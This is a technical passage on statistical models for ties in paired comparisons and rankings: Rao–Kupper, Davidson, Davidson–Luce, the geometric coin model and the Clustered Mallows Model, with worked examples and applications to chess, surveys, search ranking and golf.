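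Even with the exact sum, a strict model predicts badly when ties express real indifference. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people find B and C equally good and tie them, 8 prefer B, and 2 prefer C. Both orders are compatible with a tie and their probabilities sum to one, so the tied answers don't affect the estimate. The fitted worths of B and C are in the ratio 4 to 1, and the model predicts that 80 of the next 100 people will prefer B, 20 will prefer C and none will tie them.

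## Models that give a tie between two items its own probability

To predict that most people will tie B and C, a model needs three outcomes for the pair: a preference for B, a preference for C, and a tie. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* reports that early analysts of paired comparisons usually ignored ties or divided them between the two items, equally or at random. Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970 each added a tie-prevalence parameter to the Bradley–Terry model. Both versions are still used, for example to rank language models in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026).

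### Rao–Kupper: a difference too small to notice

The Bradley–Terry model can be written in terms of the difference an assessor feels between two items on a particular occasion:

$$\text{felt difference}=\log\frac{w_a}{w_b}+\varepsilon.$$

The random part ε follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, much like the normal. She prefers a when the felt difference is above zero, which happens with probability w_a/(w_a + w_b).

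Rao and Kupper argued that a judge's perception may not be sharp enough to detect a small difference, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, a paper on training language models. They added a threshold τ. The assessor prefers a if the felt difference is above τ, prefers b if it is below −τ, and otherwise reports a tie. With θ = e^τ, the probabilities are

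$$P(a)=\frac{w_a}{w_a+\theta w_b},\qquad P(b)=\frac{w_b}{w_b+\theta w_a},\qquad P(\text{tie})=(\theta^2-1)\,P(a)\,P(b).$$

If θ = 1, there are no ties. Two items of equal worth tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). In the race version of the model, a wins only if b takes more than θ times as long to finish.

Unlike Luce's coffee drinker, this assessor perceives the difference between the same two items differently each time, so the tie rate declines smoothly as the actual difference grows.

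Glenn and David had already used a threshold in 1960, with a normal distribution instead of the logistic. In *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, Agresti (1992) treats both models as special cases of a model with several thresholds, which also covers answers such as "strongly prefer a" and "mildly prefer a".

### Davidson: a tie as the halfway outcome

Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom instead of perception. He required the odds of preferring a to b to equal w_a/w_b, and the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities (the square root of their product). The three outcomes then have these weights:

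$$a:\ w_a\qquad\qquad b:\ w_b\qquad\qquad \text{tie}:\ \nu\sqrt{w_a w_b}.$$

Dividing each weight by their sum gives its probability. If a has worth 4, b has worth 1 and ν = 1, the weights are 4, 1 and 2, so the probabilities are 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. The weight doubles from "b" to "tie" and doubles again from "tie" to "a", which is the sense in which a tie is halfway between the two preferences. Items of equal worth tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). (Chen, Yang and colleagues write 2ν where this formula has ν, so their value of 1 corresponds to 2 here.)

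The two models make different predictions for people who tie more readily. In Davidson's model, a larger ν reduces the answers for both items by the same proportion, so the ratio of a-answers to b-answers stays the same. In the Rao–Kupper model, a higher threshold θ makes the remaining preferences more lopsided, because weak preferences for the less popular item are the most likely to become ties. If a has 1.57 times the worth of b, the ratio of a-answers to b-answers is 1.57 when θ = 1, about 1.8 when θ = 1.9, and about 2.0 when θ = 4. This change in the ratio violates Luce's axiom, but it is a reasonable description of people who state a preference only when it is clear.

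### One set of answers, five treatments

Suppose 100 people compare A and B: 45 prefer A, 25 prefer B, and 30 tie them. Under Davidson, dividing the first share by the second gives the ratio of worths, and the tie share gives ν:

$$\frac{w_A}{w_B}=\frac{0.45}{0.25}=1.8,\qquad \nu=\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{0.45\times0.25}}=0.894.$$

For Rao–Kupper, write r for w_A/w_B. The two preference probabilities become

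$$\frac{r}{r+\theta}=0.45\ \Rightarrow\ \frac r\theta=\frac{9}{11},\qquad \frac{1}{1+\theta r}=0.25\ \Rightarrow\ \theta r=3.$$

Multiplying the two results gives r² = 27/11, so r is about 1.57. Dividing them gives θ² = 11/3, so θ is about 1.915.

| Treatment | Odds for A | What the odds describe |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 45/25 = 1.80 | people who stated a preference |
| Split the ties | 60/40 = 1.50 | everyone, with each tie counted as half a vote for each item |
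| Davidson | 1.80 | people who stated a preference |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.57 | everyone, if they had no threshold and always chose |
| Glenn–David | 1.55 | the same, with a normal distribution |

These numbers measure different quantities, so none is a better estimate than the others. An analyst who reports "the odds for A" should therefore state how the analysis treated ties.

Ties are often split, with each item given half a win. Glickman's 1999 model for chess ratings in effect does this, as *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) points out, while the lecture slides *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010) describe the method as a crude alternative. Splitting ties also gives the wrong margin of error if software treats a 60 to 40 total as 100 strict answers. The software would report a standard error of 4.9 percentage points for A's share, but the correct figure is 4.1, because half-votes vary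 less than whole ones.

The treatment of ties matters more when they are common. In the earlier example of 90 ties, 8 preferences for B and 2 for C, the odds for B are 4 under Davidson, about 2.1 under Rao–Kupper and 1.13 if the ties are split.

Both models fit a single pair perfectly, since each has two parameters to match two free shares. A follow-up question could help to decide between them. If the 30 people who tied A and B had to choose, the Rao–Kupper model predicts that about 16 would take A. The Davidson model makes no prediction without a further assumption, but if Luce's axiom also holds for forced answers, it predicts about 19. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 160 people who had tied the pair. The survey design suggested earlier collects the necessary data, because it asks people both which item they would take and whether they mind.

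### When several items share one tie parameter

Davidson's model gives the same odds as dropping the ties when there is only one pair. It's easy to conclude that the model ignores ties, but this is wrong once several pairs share the same ν. Suppose people compare X with C 100 times and Y with C 100 times:

| | X against C | Y against C |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, losses, ties | 55, 35, 10 | 30, 15, 55 |
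| Odds with ties dropped | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| Odds with ties split | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Worth relative to C, Davidson | 1.84 | 1.57 |
| Worth relative to C, Rao–Kupper | 1.73 | 1.34 |

Y comes out ahead of X if the ties are dropped, but behind X under every other treatment. With a shared parameter, a tie is evidence that two items are close, so Y's 55 ties pull its worth towards C's.

Whether that is right depends on whether the parameter is shared. Here the Davidson fit predicts about 32 ties for X and 33 for Y, but the data contain 10 and 55. An analyst who sees such a mismatch should not trust the order of X and Y. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* questions Davidson's practice of fitting the worths and the tie parameter together, and proposes estimating the worths first.

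The models also need different summaries of the data. In *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) list the totals sufficient to fit Davidson's model, which are each item's wins plus half its ties, and the overall number of ties. If every pair is compared equally often, the model therefore ranks the items in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. Counting each tie as half a win for both items and fitting Bradley–Terry gives the same order but different estimated worths. The Rao–Kupper model needs the separate counts for every pair.

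Rao and Kupper, Davidson, and Glenn and David illustrated their models with the same data, in which 30 secretaries compared five typewriter ribbons in pairs. Counting points from the table that Agresti reprints gives the ribbons totals of 179, 141, 131, 103 and 46. Agresti's own models, which also use the strength of each preference, rank the ribbons in the same order.

These models normally treat every answer as independent, which is doubtful when the same people judge every pair. Agresti had 53 students compare Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi. Treating their answers as independent gave a p-value of about 0.02, fairly strong evidence that the drinks differed. Allowing for repeated answers from the same student raised the p-value to about 0.18. He cautions against generalising from so small a sample.

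### Ties that come from a coarse rating scale

Some ties arise without anyone comparing the items. If people rate films as "liked" or "not liked" and an analyst turns the ratings into comparisons, two films tie whenever a person gives them the same rating. Suppose 80% of people like film a, 60% like film b, and the ratings are independent. Then 32% like only a, 12% like only b, and the remaining 56% rate both the same.

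Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, prove that such ratings lead to Davidson's formula. Let g be the odds that someone likes a film, here 4 for a and 1.5 for b. The outcomes "only a", "only b" and "same rating" have probabilities in proportion to g_a, g_b and 1 + g_a g_b. This is Davidson's model with g as the worth and a separate tie parameter for each pair:

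$$\nu_{ab}=\frac{1+g_a g_b}{\sqrt{g_a g_b}}\ \ge\ 2.$$

The lower limit follows from the fact that (1 − √(g_a g_b))² can't be negative. In the example, ν is about 2.86.

Equally popular films therefore tie at least half the time. The rate is 50% if half of the audience likes each film, and 82% if either nine-tenths or one-tenth of the audience likes each one. These ties occur because the scale has too few levels to separate the films, so they aren't evidence that anyone finds the films equally good.

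The 45/25/30 data have a ν of 0.894, which is outside this limit, so they can't have come from independent two-level ratings. They could have come from two-level ratings only if people who liked A tended not to like B.

With more levels on the rating scale, two films are less likely to get the same rating by accident. But converting the ratings to a tied ranking discards the size of the differences between them, even if the analyst keeps every tie. For example, ratings of 1 and 5 produce the same comparison as ratings of 4 and 5.

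Chen and colleagues tested the value of the original ratings on MovieLens data from 234 people who had each rated the same five films on a five-level scale. They fitted a joint model of the ratings, which accounted for age and gender, to 170 people and predicted preferences between the films for the other 64. They compared this model with a strict Plackett–Luce model fitted after breaking the ties. When they broke ties at random, the total error was 0.65 for the ratings model and 0.72 for Plackett–Luce. The strict model did better on pairs with a clear favourite, such as *Airplane!* over *Desperately Seeking Susan*, than on pairs near an even split.

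This result is modest evidence for keeping the ratings, but it doesn't show how well a model with ties would have done. Chen and colleagues fitted Davidson's model to the films only after reducing the ratings to two levels, where it and the ratings model behaved very similarly, as the proof suggests they should. Their simulations with five levels did include Davidson's model. The Brier score, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 0.1449 for the ratings model, 0.1451 for Davidson's model and 0.1455 for strict Plackett–Luce. The ratings model's advantage over Davidson's was tiny even though the simulated data came from the ratings model itself.

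### Which data can tell the models apart

The Rao–Kupper model implies that the tie share divided by the product of the two preference shares is constant across pairs, while the Davidson model implies that the tie share divided by the square root of that product is constant. An analyst can compute both ratios for every pair and see which varies less.

Close pairs reveal little, because both models predict nearly the same tie rate for them. The difference appears when one item is far ahead. As the gap in log worth grows, the tie rate eventually falls in proportion to e^(−gap) under Rao–Kupper but only e^(−gap/2) under Davidson. The table starts from the parameters fitted to the 45/25/30 data and shows the predicted tie rate for other pairs:

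| Preferences for the stronger item, per preference for the weaker | Ties, Davidson | Ties, Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 1.8 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 26% | 24% |
| 9 | 21% | 17% |
| 25 | 15% | 8% |
| 100 | 8% | 2% |

Distinguishing the models reliably would take about 600 comparisons of a 9-to-1 pair, or about 200 of a 25-to-1 pair, even if the analyst already knew the exact tie rate for close pairs. Studies that concentrate on close contests to save effort leave out the pairs that are most useful for distinguishing the models.

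The typewriter data are too small to distinguish Davidson's model from the Rao–Kupper model. In the most lopsided pair, one ribbon won 26 comparisons, lost 1 and tied 3. Davidson's model predicts about 2.8 ties for that pair, and the Rao–Kupper model predicts about 2.1. Agresti found that the general versions of all three models fitted the full seven-point answers well.

Both models assume that the tie rate depends only on the gap between the items, which can be wrong. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 games from international chess tournaments and found more draws between stronger players, even at the same difference in rating. He extended Davidson's model to let the draw rate vary with the players' average strength, and fitted several versions to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open. In five of six comparisons between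 otherwise identical models, the version that let the draw rate vary with strength fitted better. The exception was a pair of models that ignored both the players' earlier ratings and the advantage of playing white.

Draws become moderately more common as players get stronger, according to Glickman's best-fitting model. Ignoring the advantage of playing white, the model implies that evenly matched players draw about 24% of games at average strength and about 28% when both are roughly 350 rating points stronger.

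Glickman's explanation that strong players draw more often because they make fewer mistakes has no obvious counterpart in a taste test. But coarse ratings can produce a similar pattern, because two films that nearly everyone likes tie more often than two films that divide the audience. Two films that almost nobody likes also tie often under coarse ratings, and a model whose draw rate only rises with average strength cannot describe this. A plot of the tie rate against each pair's average worth, for pairs with similar gaps in worth, would show either pattern.

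## Models for rankings with tied groups

Davidson's model and the Rao–Kupper model handle one pair of items at a time. An analyst could apply either model separately to the six pairs in A | B, C | D, but this would also give probability to patterns that no tied ranking can express, such as A over C with B tied to both. Models for whole rankings avoid this by building the ranking one group at a time. The assessor chooses her top group from all the items, then the next group from those left, and so on until none remain.

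### Davidson–Luce: a weight for every possible group

Firth and colleagues extended Davidson's model so that any subset of the items can win a comparison together. With three items there are seven possible outcomes: three single winners, three two-way ties and one three-way tie. A group G of t items has the weight

$$\delta_t\Big(\prod_{i\in G}w_i\Big)^{1/t},\qquad \delta_1=1,$$

which is the geometric mean of the group's worths multiplied by a tie-prevalence parameter for ties of that size. Dividing this weight by the total for all possible groups gives a probability. Turner and colleagues apply the formula at each stage of a ranking and multiply the results. If every δ after δ₁ is zero, the product is the ordinary Plackett–Luce probability.

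The ranking A | B, C | D again serves as an example, with worths 4, 2, 2 and 1, δ₂ = 0.5 and no ties of more than two items. At the first stage, the four single items have a total weight of 9. The geometric means of the six pairs sum to 12.49, so the pairs have a total weight of 0.5 × 12.49 = 6.24. A comes first alone with probability 4/15.24 = 0.262. At the second stage, the single items B, C and D have a total weight of 5 and their pairs 2.41. The pair B, C has weight 0.5 × √(2 × 2) = 1, so it comes next with probability 1/7.41 = 0.135. Only D is left, so it comes last with probability 1, and the whole ranking has probability 0.262 × 0.135 = 0.035.

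The tie parameters are easiest to interpret when all items have equal worth. With three such items, the single-winner outcomes have a total weight of 3, the two-way ties 3δ₂ and the three-way tie δ₃. A three-way tie therefore has probability δ₃/(3 + 3δ₂ + δ₃). If there is no three-way tie, a two-way tie has probability δ₂/(1 + δ₂).

The same value of δ₂ produces more ties in a longer list, because a longer list contains more pairs. With δ₂ = 0.5 and no larger ties, equal items tie for first place in 20% of answers in lists of two, 33% in lists of three and 69% in lists of ten. An analyst who estimates δ₂ from lists of three shouldn't expect the same tie rate in lists of ten. For the same reason, ties among items of similar worth become rarer further down the ranking, as fewer items remain.

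Davidson's rule that a tie counts as half a win also generalises: if t items share a win, each gets 1/t of it. Firth and colleagues illustrate this with a small tournament in which each contest involves three of four players and is worth 6 points:

| Players | Winner | Points |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | B | 6 to B |
| A, C, D | A and C tie | 3 each |
| A, B, D | B and D tie | 3 each |
| A, B, C | all three tie | 2 each |

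The points totals are 5 for A, 11 for B, 5 for C and 3 for D. The fitted model puts the players in the same order, with A and C level, and its expected points match these totals exactly. The estimated worths are extreme, as expected with only four contests. B's is about 957 times D's, and A's and C's are each about 8 times D's.

The agreement with a points table holds when every contest is a single choice and the design is balanced. It doesn't hold for full rankings, because the assessor eventually chooses every item. An untied item earns the same credit whether it comes second or eighth, and the model distinguishes the two cases by how often the assessor passed the item over.

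Some data consist of single choices. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* applies Davidson–Luce to language models that attempt the same question, treating those that answer correctly as tied winners. It discards questions that all or none of the models answer correctly.

### The geometric model: one coin per item

Baker and Scarf (2021), in *Modifying Bradley-Terry and other ranking models to allow ties*, start from the race that underlies Plackett–Luce but measure time in whole rounds, so items can finish together. Henderson independently arrived at the same model and gave a closed formula for its likelihood.

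Each item i has a coin that succeeds with probability s_i. Each coin is flipped once per round until its first success. Items whose coins succeed in an earlier round rank higher, and items whose coins first succeed in the same round tie. The number of rounds an item needs follows a geometric distribution, which gives the model its name.

Coins have no memory, so once a group has succeeded, the remaining items are in the same position as at the start. Rounds with no success at all don't affect the ranking. The probability that group G comes next, when R is the set of items still flipping, is therefore the chance that everyone in G succeeds and everyone else fails, given at least one success:

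$$P(G\text{ next})=\frac{\prod_{i\in G}s_i\;\prod_{i\in R\setminus G}(1-s_i)}{1-\prod_{i\in R}(1-s_i)}.$$

The probability of a tied ranking is the product of these terms over its groups. For a top-k answer, the product includes only the groups the assessor ranked, as in Plackett–Luce.

Give A, B, C and D success chances of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. For A | B, C | D the two stages are

$$\frac{0.6\times0.6\times0.6\times0.8}{1-0.4\times0.6\times0.6\times0.8}=0.195,\qquad \frac{0.4\times0.4\times0.8}{1-0.6\times0.6\times0.8}=0.180,$$

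and their product is again about 0.035. The two models agree here because of the numbers chosen, and they would differ on most other answers.

In Plackett–Luce only the ratios of the worths matter, but this model also depends on the overall level of the success chances, which determines how common ties are. With the chances above, two or more items tie for first place in 60% of answers. Dividing all four chances by ten reduces this to 6%, and dividing them by a hundred reduces it to 0.6%. The probability that A comes first alone rises from 0.195 to 0.359 and then 0.373. Its limit is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, the Plackett–Luce probability for worths in the ratio 0.6 : 0.4 : 0.4 : 0.2. Henderson proves that the whole model approaches Plackett–Luce as the chances shrink in proportion.

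Baker and Scarf also derive Davidson's model from coins. In their version for sports where the highest score wins, two competitors have average scores m₁ and m₂, and the weights are m₁ for a win by the first, m₂ for a win by the second and 1 for a draw. If each competitor's average score depends on the ratio of its strength to its opponent's, these weights become Davidson's, with the geometric mean of the two strengths as the weight for a draw. This gives a reason for a formula they otherwise call ad hoc, though the reasoning suits a match between opponents better than a respondent judging desserts.

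### Why a real tie is less likely than a hidden order

With the same worths, a strict model that treats the order of B and C as unrecorded gave A | B, C | D a probability of 0.237. That figure covers everyone who puts A first and D last, whatever they think of B and C, while the 0.035 covers only those who also find B and C equal.

The gap between the models narrows when we include the rankings that order B and C. Davidson–Luce gives A | B | C | D and A | C | B | D a probability of 0.038 each. Adding these to the probability of the ranking that ties B and C gives a total probability of 0.112 that A is alone in first place and D is alone in last. The geometric model gives a total of 0.100. This total is the right quantity to use when some assessors find B and C equal but the survey asks only for the best and worst items.

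The rest of the gap comes from ties elsewhere in the list. Four items have 75 possible rankings when ties are allowed, and many of these tie A or D with another item. A strict model assigns all its probability to rankings without ties. With the parameters used here, such rankings make up only 33% of answers under Davidson–Luce and 20% under the geometric model.

### Which items tie

In the Davidson–Luce model, two items compared on their own are most likely to tie when they have equal worth. In the geometric model, an item can be more likely to tie with a stronger item than with an equal one. For example, an item with a 0.4 chance of success in each round ties with an equal item 25% of the time, but with an item whose chance is 0.9 about 38% of the time. Strong items tend to succeed in the first round or two, so ties are concentrated at the top of the ranking.

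In Henderson's reversed version, the last item to succeed ranks first, so preferred items have lower chances of success and ties occur mostly at the bottom of the ranking. This is often more plausible for surveys, since people can usually distinguish among their favourites better than among items they care little about.

Neither version suits a respondent who has a clear favourite, a clear last choice and eight equal items in between. The eight middle items need a fairly high chance of success to succeed in the same round, but this makes some of them likely to tie with the favourite. The best compromise is a success chance of about one half for each middle item, and even then the probability of any particular answer with tie pattern (1, 8, 1) is at most about 1 in 65,000 in either version. Davidson–Luce can match how often such an answer occurs in the data because δ₈ is a separate parameter,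 though the worths may have to be extreme.

The two models also differ in how they respond to adding or removing an item. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026), a paper on comparing optimisation algorithms, objects to modelling ties directly, because the chance that one item beats another would then depend on whether a third ties with either of them. The objection is fair for Davidson–Luce rankings. In the example, the odds that B finishes ahead of D rather than behind it are 2 to 1 when they are the only items, and about 1.8 to 1 when C is also on the list. The objection doesn't apply to the geometric model, because each item flips its own coin and removing C leaves every probability about B and D unchanged.

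The paper's own solution keeps Plackett–Luce and averages the log-likelihood over all orders of a tied group. In expectation, this is the same as breaking ties at random, so it has the bias described earlier.

### Parameters and computing cost

For n items, Davidson–Luce has n − 1 free worths and up to n − 1 tie parameters, while the geometric model has only n success probabilities. With ten items, Davidson–Luce has up to 18 parameters and the geometric model has 10. With two items, both have two. The extra parameters let Davidson–Luce fit data in which, for example, three-way ties are common and two-way ties are rare, but estimating them requires enough ties of each size.

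The larger practical difficulty is the denominator, which covers all 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups of the n remaining items: 15 for four items, 1,023 for ten and 4,294,967,295 for 32. The *PlackettLuce* package reduces the work by setting the parameter to zero for ties larger than any in the data. For ten items with ties of up to four, this leaves 385 groups at the first stage, but the fitted model then gives any larger tie zero probability.

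Turner and colleagues expect the package to work well with ties of up to four items. They tested it on 5,000 rankings of 10 items each, drawn from a pool of 100, with ties of up to four. Fitting the model took 18 seconds, and computing the standard errors took another 15. The current package description, R-universe's *Plackett-Luce Models for Rankings*, lists ties among any number of items, so the limit is computing time and memory. For larger ties, Turner and colleagues suggest the rank-ordered logit or a Mallows model, but these are suitable only when the tied items have an underlying order that the data don't show.

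It is possible to compute the denominator without listing the groups. For two-way ties, the sum of the geometric means over all pairs is

$$\sum_{i<j}\sqrt{w_iw_j}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\sqrt{w_i}\big)^2-\sum_i w_i}{2},$$

which gives (5.83² − 9)/2 = 12.49 for the four items in the example. For larger ties, a program can build up the corresponding sum by adding one item at a time. With 32 items and ties of every size, this takes fewer than 17,000 multiplications. An analyst who needs Davidson–Luce for large ties could therefore program it, but would still have to estimate a parameter for each tie size.

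The geometric model needs only one factor per item at each stage. Henderson fits it by repeatedly drawing the number of rounds each stage took, given the current success probabilities, and then drawing new success probabilities given those rounds. Both draws come from standard distributions, so the method needs no tuning.

### Three data sets

Henderson tested the geometric model on data of very different shapes:

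| Data | Rankings | Items | Time for 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate puddings, compared in pairs | 745 | 6 | 3.6 seconds |
| Spacecraft trajectories, ranked in full | 10 | 32 | 13 seconds |
| Golf tournaments, with some players unranked | 46 | 631 | 19 minutes |

He compared versions with the leave-one-out information criterion (LOOIC), which estimates how well a model would predict each observation from the others, with lower values indicating better prediction.

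The pudding data come from Davidson's 1970 paper. The standard version ranks the brands 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The reversed version and Davidson's model both swap brands 2 and 5, giving 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. The LOOIC is 1632.2 for the standard version, 1629.9 for the reversed one and 1631.4 for Davidson's model, each with a standard error of about 8, so the data give no reason to prefer any of the three. An analyst can safely report only that brand 6 came first each time, and even that lead is uncertain. Turner and colleagues fitted the same data and found at most borderline evidence that any brand differed from brand 1.

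The models agree much more closely on how common ties are. With success chances near 0.43, two equally good puddings tie about 27% of the time. Henderson's estimate of 0.753 for Davidson's tie parameter also gives about 27%.

In the second data set, ten teams of scientists ranked 32 pairs of trajectories for the NASA mission that became Voyager. Only two teams reported no ties. Half of the teams tied more than four items together, and the largest tie included 24. Henderson notes that the *PlackettLuce* package cannot fit these data.

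Here the standard version puts trajectory pair 27 first, while the reversed version puts pair 22 first and pair 27 fifth. The reversed version has the lower (better) LOOIC, 1828.8 against 1901.5, with standard errors of about 30. This would make sense if the teams separated the trajectories they wanted and grouped together those they didn't. NASA chose pair 22, which Henderson finds reassuring. But NASA used these same preferences to help make its choice, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. Ten rankings is also a small sample for this kind of comparison.

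The golf data cover 47 tournaments in 2021. Henderson fitted the standard version to the first 46 and used it to predict the last, which had 20 players. Golfers who missed the cut, when the weaker players drop out at halfway, enter the likelihood as unranked players below the others.

The model gave the winner, Viktor Hovland, a 6.8% chance, close to the 7.0% implied by betting odds. It gave the highest chance, 8.9%, to Jordan Spieth, who finished last. One tournament can't show whether such forecasts are accurate, but their similarity to the betting odds for most players suggests that they are sensible. The forecast of ties matters more here. The 20 players finished in 12 groups, which had a probability of 6.7% under the model. The model predicted somewhat more groups, and so fewer ties, but 12 was well within the plausible range.

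### Models over ordered partitions

Machine-learning researchers developed a similar model for search engines, where human judges grade documents on a short scale and many documents get the same grade. Tran, Phung and Venkatesh (2010), in *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank*, also choose one group at a time, with two alternative weights for a group. One is the geometric mean of its worths, which makes the model equal to Davidson–Luce with every tie parameter fixed at 1. The other is the ordinary average, which makes the denominator simple. If n items remain, the probability that group G comes next is

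$$\frac{1}{2^n-1}\times\frac{\text{average worth in }G}{\text{average worth of the remaining items}}.$$

The model is as fast to compute as Plackett–Luce but has no parameter for how common ties are. Summing the formula over single items gives a probability of n/(2ⁿ − 1) that some item comes first alone, whatever the worths. For ten items this is 10/1,023, or about 1%, so the model would be useless for predicting ties in a survey where most people can name a favourite.

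It can still order items well. Tran and colleagues used data from a Yahoo competition, with 473,134 documents returned for 19,944 queries and graded from 0 to 4. They trained on about 90% of the queries and tested on the rest. On a measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top, their best model scored 0.5045, compared with 0.4955 for a method based on Plackett–Luce, 0.4946 for one based on Rao–Kupper and 0.4941 for one based on Davidson.

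With a larger set of document features, the advantage shrank, with a score of 0.5086 against 0.5049 for the best existing method, which was based on Bradley–Terry. One of the three new models scored lower than that method, at 0.5040, although the paper describes all three as better than the existing methods. The Plackett–Luce method was also at a disadvantage because the sorting program had broken its ties arbitrarily. The results support keeping ties when training a search engine, but the experiments didn't test whether the model gives ties realistic probabilities.

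*Learning From Ordered Sets and Applications in Collaborative Ranking* (2014) describes a later model that assigns a weight to the whole ordered grouping instead of building it stage by stage. The model explores the possible ordered groupings by splitting and merging groups.

### Comparing models with and without ties

Analysts often choose between models by comparing their likelihoods, directly or through measures such as the AIC, which penalises extra parameters. This works among models that allow ties if they are fitted to the same answers, but not between a model that allows ties and a strict model that sums the probabilities of the orders compatible with the ties.

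In the example, the strict model gives A | B, C | D a likelihood of 0.237 and Davidson–Luce gives it 0.035, but these two numbers can't be compared directly. Each strict ranking of four items is compatible with eight tied rankings, one for each tie pattern, so the strict likelihoods of all 75 tied rankings add up to 8, while the Davidson–Luce probabilities add up to 1. For ten items, the strict total is 512. When ties are common, an analyst who compared the likelihoods directly would nearly always prefer the strict model, even if it described the ties badly.

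The comparison becomes fair if the strict model also has to predict the tie pattern. The simplest way is to multiply its likelihood by the pattern's probability, estimated from how often people use that pattern. If all eight patterns were equally common, the strict model's 0.237 would become 0.237/8 = 0.030, slightly below the 0.035 from Davidson–Luce. This assumes that where people put their ties is unrelated to which items they like. The analyst can then test both models on answers set aside before fitting, and the model that gives those answers higher probability is the better description. With many items, some patterns in the set-aside answers will be missing from the answers used for fitting, so the analyst should give unseen patterns a small probability instead of zero.

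To find where a model goes wrong, even when it scores well, the analyst can simulate many datasets from the fitted model and compare them with the real data, as Henderson did with the number of groups in the golf tournament. For rankings with a tied middle, useful quantities to compare are the size of the largest group and how often ties occur at the top, in the middle and at the bottom, because a geometric model could reproduce the average number of groups and still put the ties in the wrong places.

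Items can also tie more or less often than their overall strength would suggest. In Baker and Scarf's analysis of 1,480 cricket test matches between ten national teams, India drew more often than its overall strength would suggest, and Australia drew less often. A model that gave each team separate attacking and defensive strengths fitted significantly better than Davidson's model, even after allowing for the nine extra parameters.

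They then compared predicted and observed wins, draws and losses for pairs of teams that had met often enough. The differences were no larger than chance would produce for the coin-based version (p = 0.34), but too large to attribute to chance for a version based on the Poisson distribution (p = 0.02). In a survey, the same comparison could show that one unfamiliar item accounts for many of the ties. The analyst should then check how answers about that item were coded before adding parameters to the model.

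## The Clustered Mallows Model: finding ties in a group's ranking

The Davidson–Luce model and the geometric model assign probability to ties in people's answers. The Clustered Mallows Model instead treats every answer as a strict ranking, full or partial, and allows ties in the group's consensus ranking. Piancastelli's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Modelling and Inference for Statistical Models with Intractable Likelihoods* (2023), developed a Mallows model with a tied consensus, and Piancastelli and Friel released the Clustered Mallows Model as a preprint in 2024.

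Critchlow extended the usual distances between strict rankings to tied ones in 1985. Marden used them in 1995 to test whether rankings are random, by measuring how far they lie from a ranking that ties everything. Piancastelli and Friel use the same distances in the Clustered Mallows Model to estimate which items a group ties.

### Cutting each answer to match the consensus

The analyst first chooses a tie pattern for the consensus, such as (1, 8, 1). The model then cuts every answer into groups of the same sizes. With this pattern, a respondent's first item forms the top group, her last item forms the bottom group, and the eight items between them form the middle group, in whatever order she gave them. If z is the consensus and d(r, z) is the distance between it and the cut version of answer r, the probability of r is

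$$P(r)=\frac{e^{-\alpha\,d(r,z)}}{\Psi(\alpha)}.$$

As in the ordinary Mallows model, a larger α means answers lie closer to the consensus. Ten groups of one item each give the ordinary Mallows model, and one group of ten makes all orders equally likely. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 7) describes people who agree on their top three items and nothing else, and (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1) describes people who also agree on their bottom two.

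Piancastelli and Friel offer a Hamming and a Kendall version of the distance and illustrate both with five items, labelled here with letters instead of their numbers. The consensus is b, c | a, d | e, and an assessor answers b | a | c | d | e. The consensus has tie pattern (2, 2, 1), so the model divides her answer into a, b | c, d | e.

The Hamming distance counts the items that are in the wrong group. Item a is in the first group instead of the second, and c is in the second instead of the first, so the distance is 2.

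The Kendall version compares pairs. Let n_ij be the number of items that the answer puts in group i and the consensus puts in group j. The distance is

$$d_K=\sum_i\sum_j n_{ij}\sum_{i'>i}\;\sum_{j'\le j}n_{i'j'}.$$

The formula looks at every pair that the cut answer puts in different groups. It adds 1 if the consensus puts the pair in the opposite order (j′ < j) or ties it (j′ = j). In the example:

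| Pair | Consensus | Cut answer | Adds to the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | c ahead | a ahead | 1 |
| b, c | tie | b ahead | 1 |
| a, d | tie | a ahead | 1 |
| a, b | b ahead | tie | 0 |
| c, d | c ahead | tie | 0 |
| the four pairs with e | e behind | e behind | 0 |

(The tenth pair, b and d, has the same order in both.) The total is 3.

The formula appears to treat the two rankings unequally, because a tie costs 1 if it is only in the consensus and nothing if it is only in the answer. But two rankings with the same group sizes tie the same number of pairs. After removing the pairs that both of them tie, equal numbers remain on each side, so T₁ = T₂ in the notation used earlier for comparing tied rankings. Therefore

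$$d_K=D+T_1=D+\tfrac12(T_1+T_2),$$

which is K(1/2), the distance that counts a one-sided tie as half a disagreement. In the example, D is 1 and both T₁ and T₂ are 2, which again gives 3.

### What the cut throws away

Take the pattern (1, 8, 1). Only the first and last items of an answer matter, so the 3,628,800 possible orders reduce to 90 cases, and these have only a few different distances:

| What the answer has in first and last place | Cases | Hamming | Kendall |
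|---|---|---|---|
| The group's favourite first and its last choice last | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One end right, a middle item at the other | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Middle items at both ends | 56 | 4 | 15 |
| The favourite last or the last choice first, a middle item at the other end | 16 | 3 | 16 |
| The favourite and the last choice exchanged | 1 | 2 | 17 |

The Hamming distance ignores how far an item has moved, so it is a poor choice when the order of the clusters matters. For example, someone who swaps the group's favourite and least favourite items is at distance 2, closer to the consensus than someone who moves two middling items to the ends.

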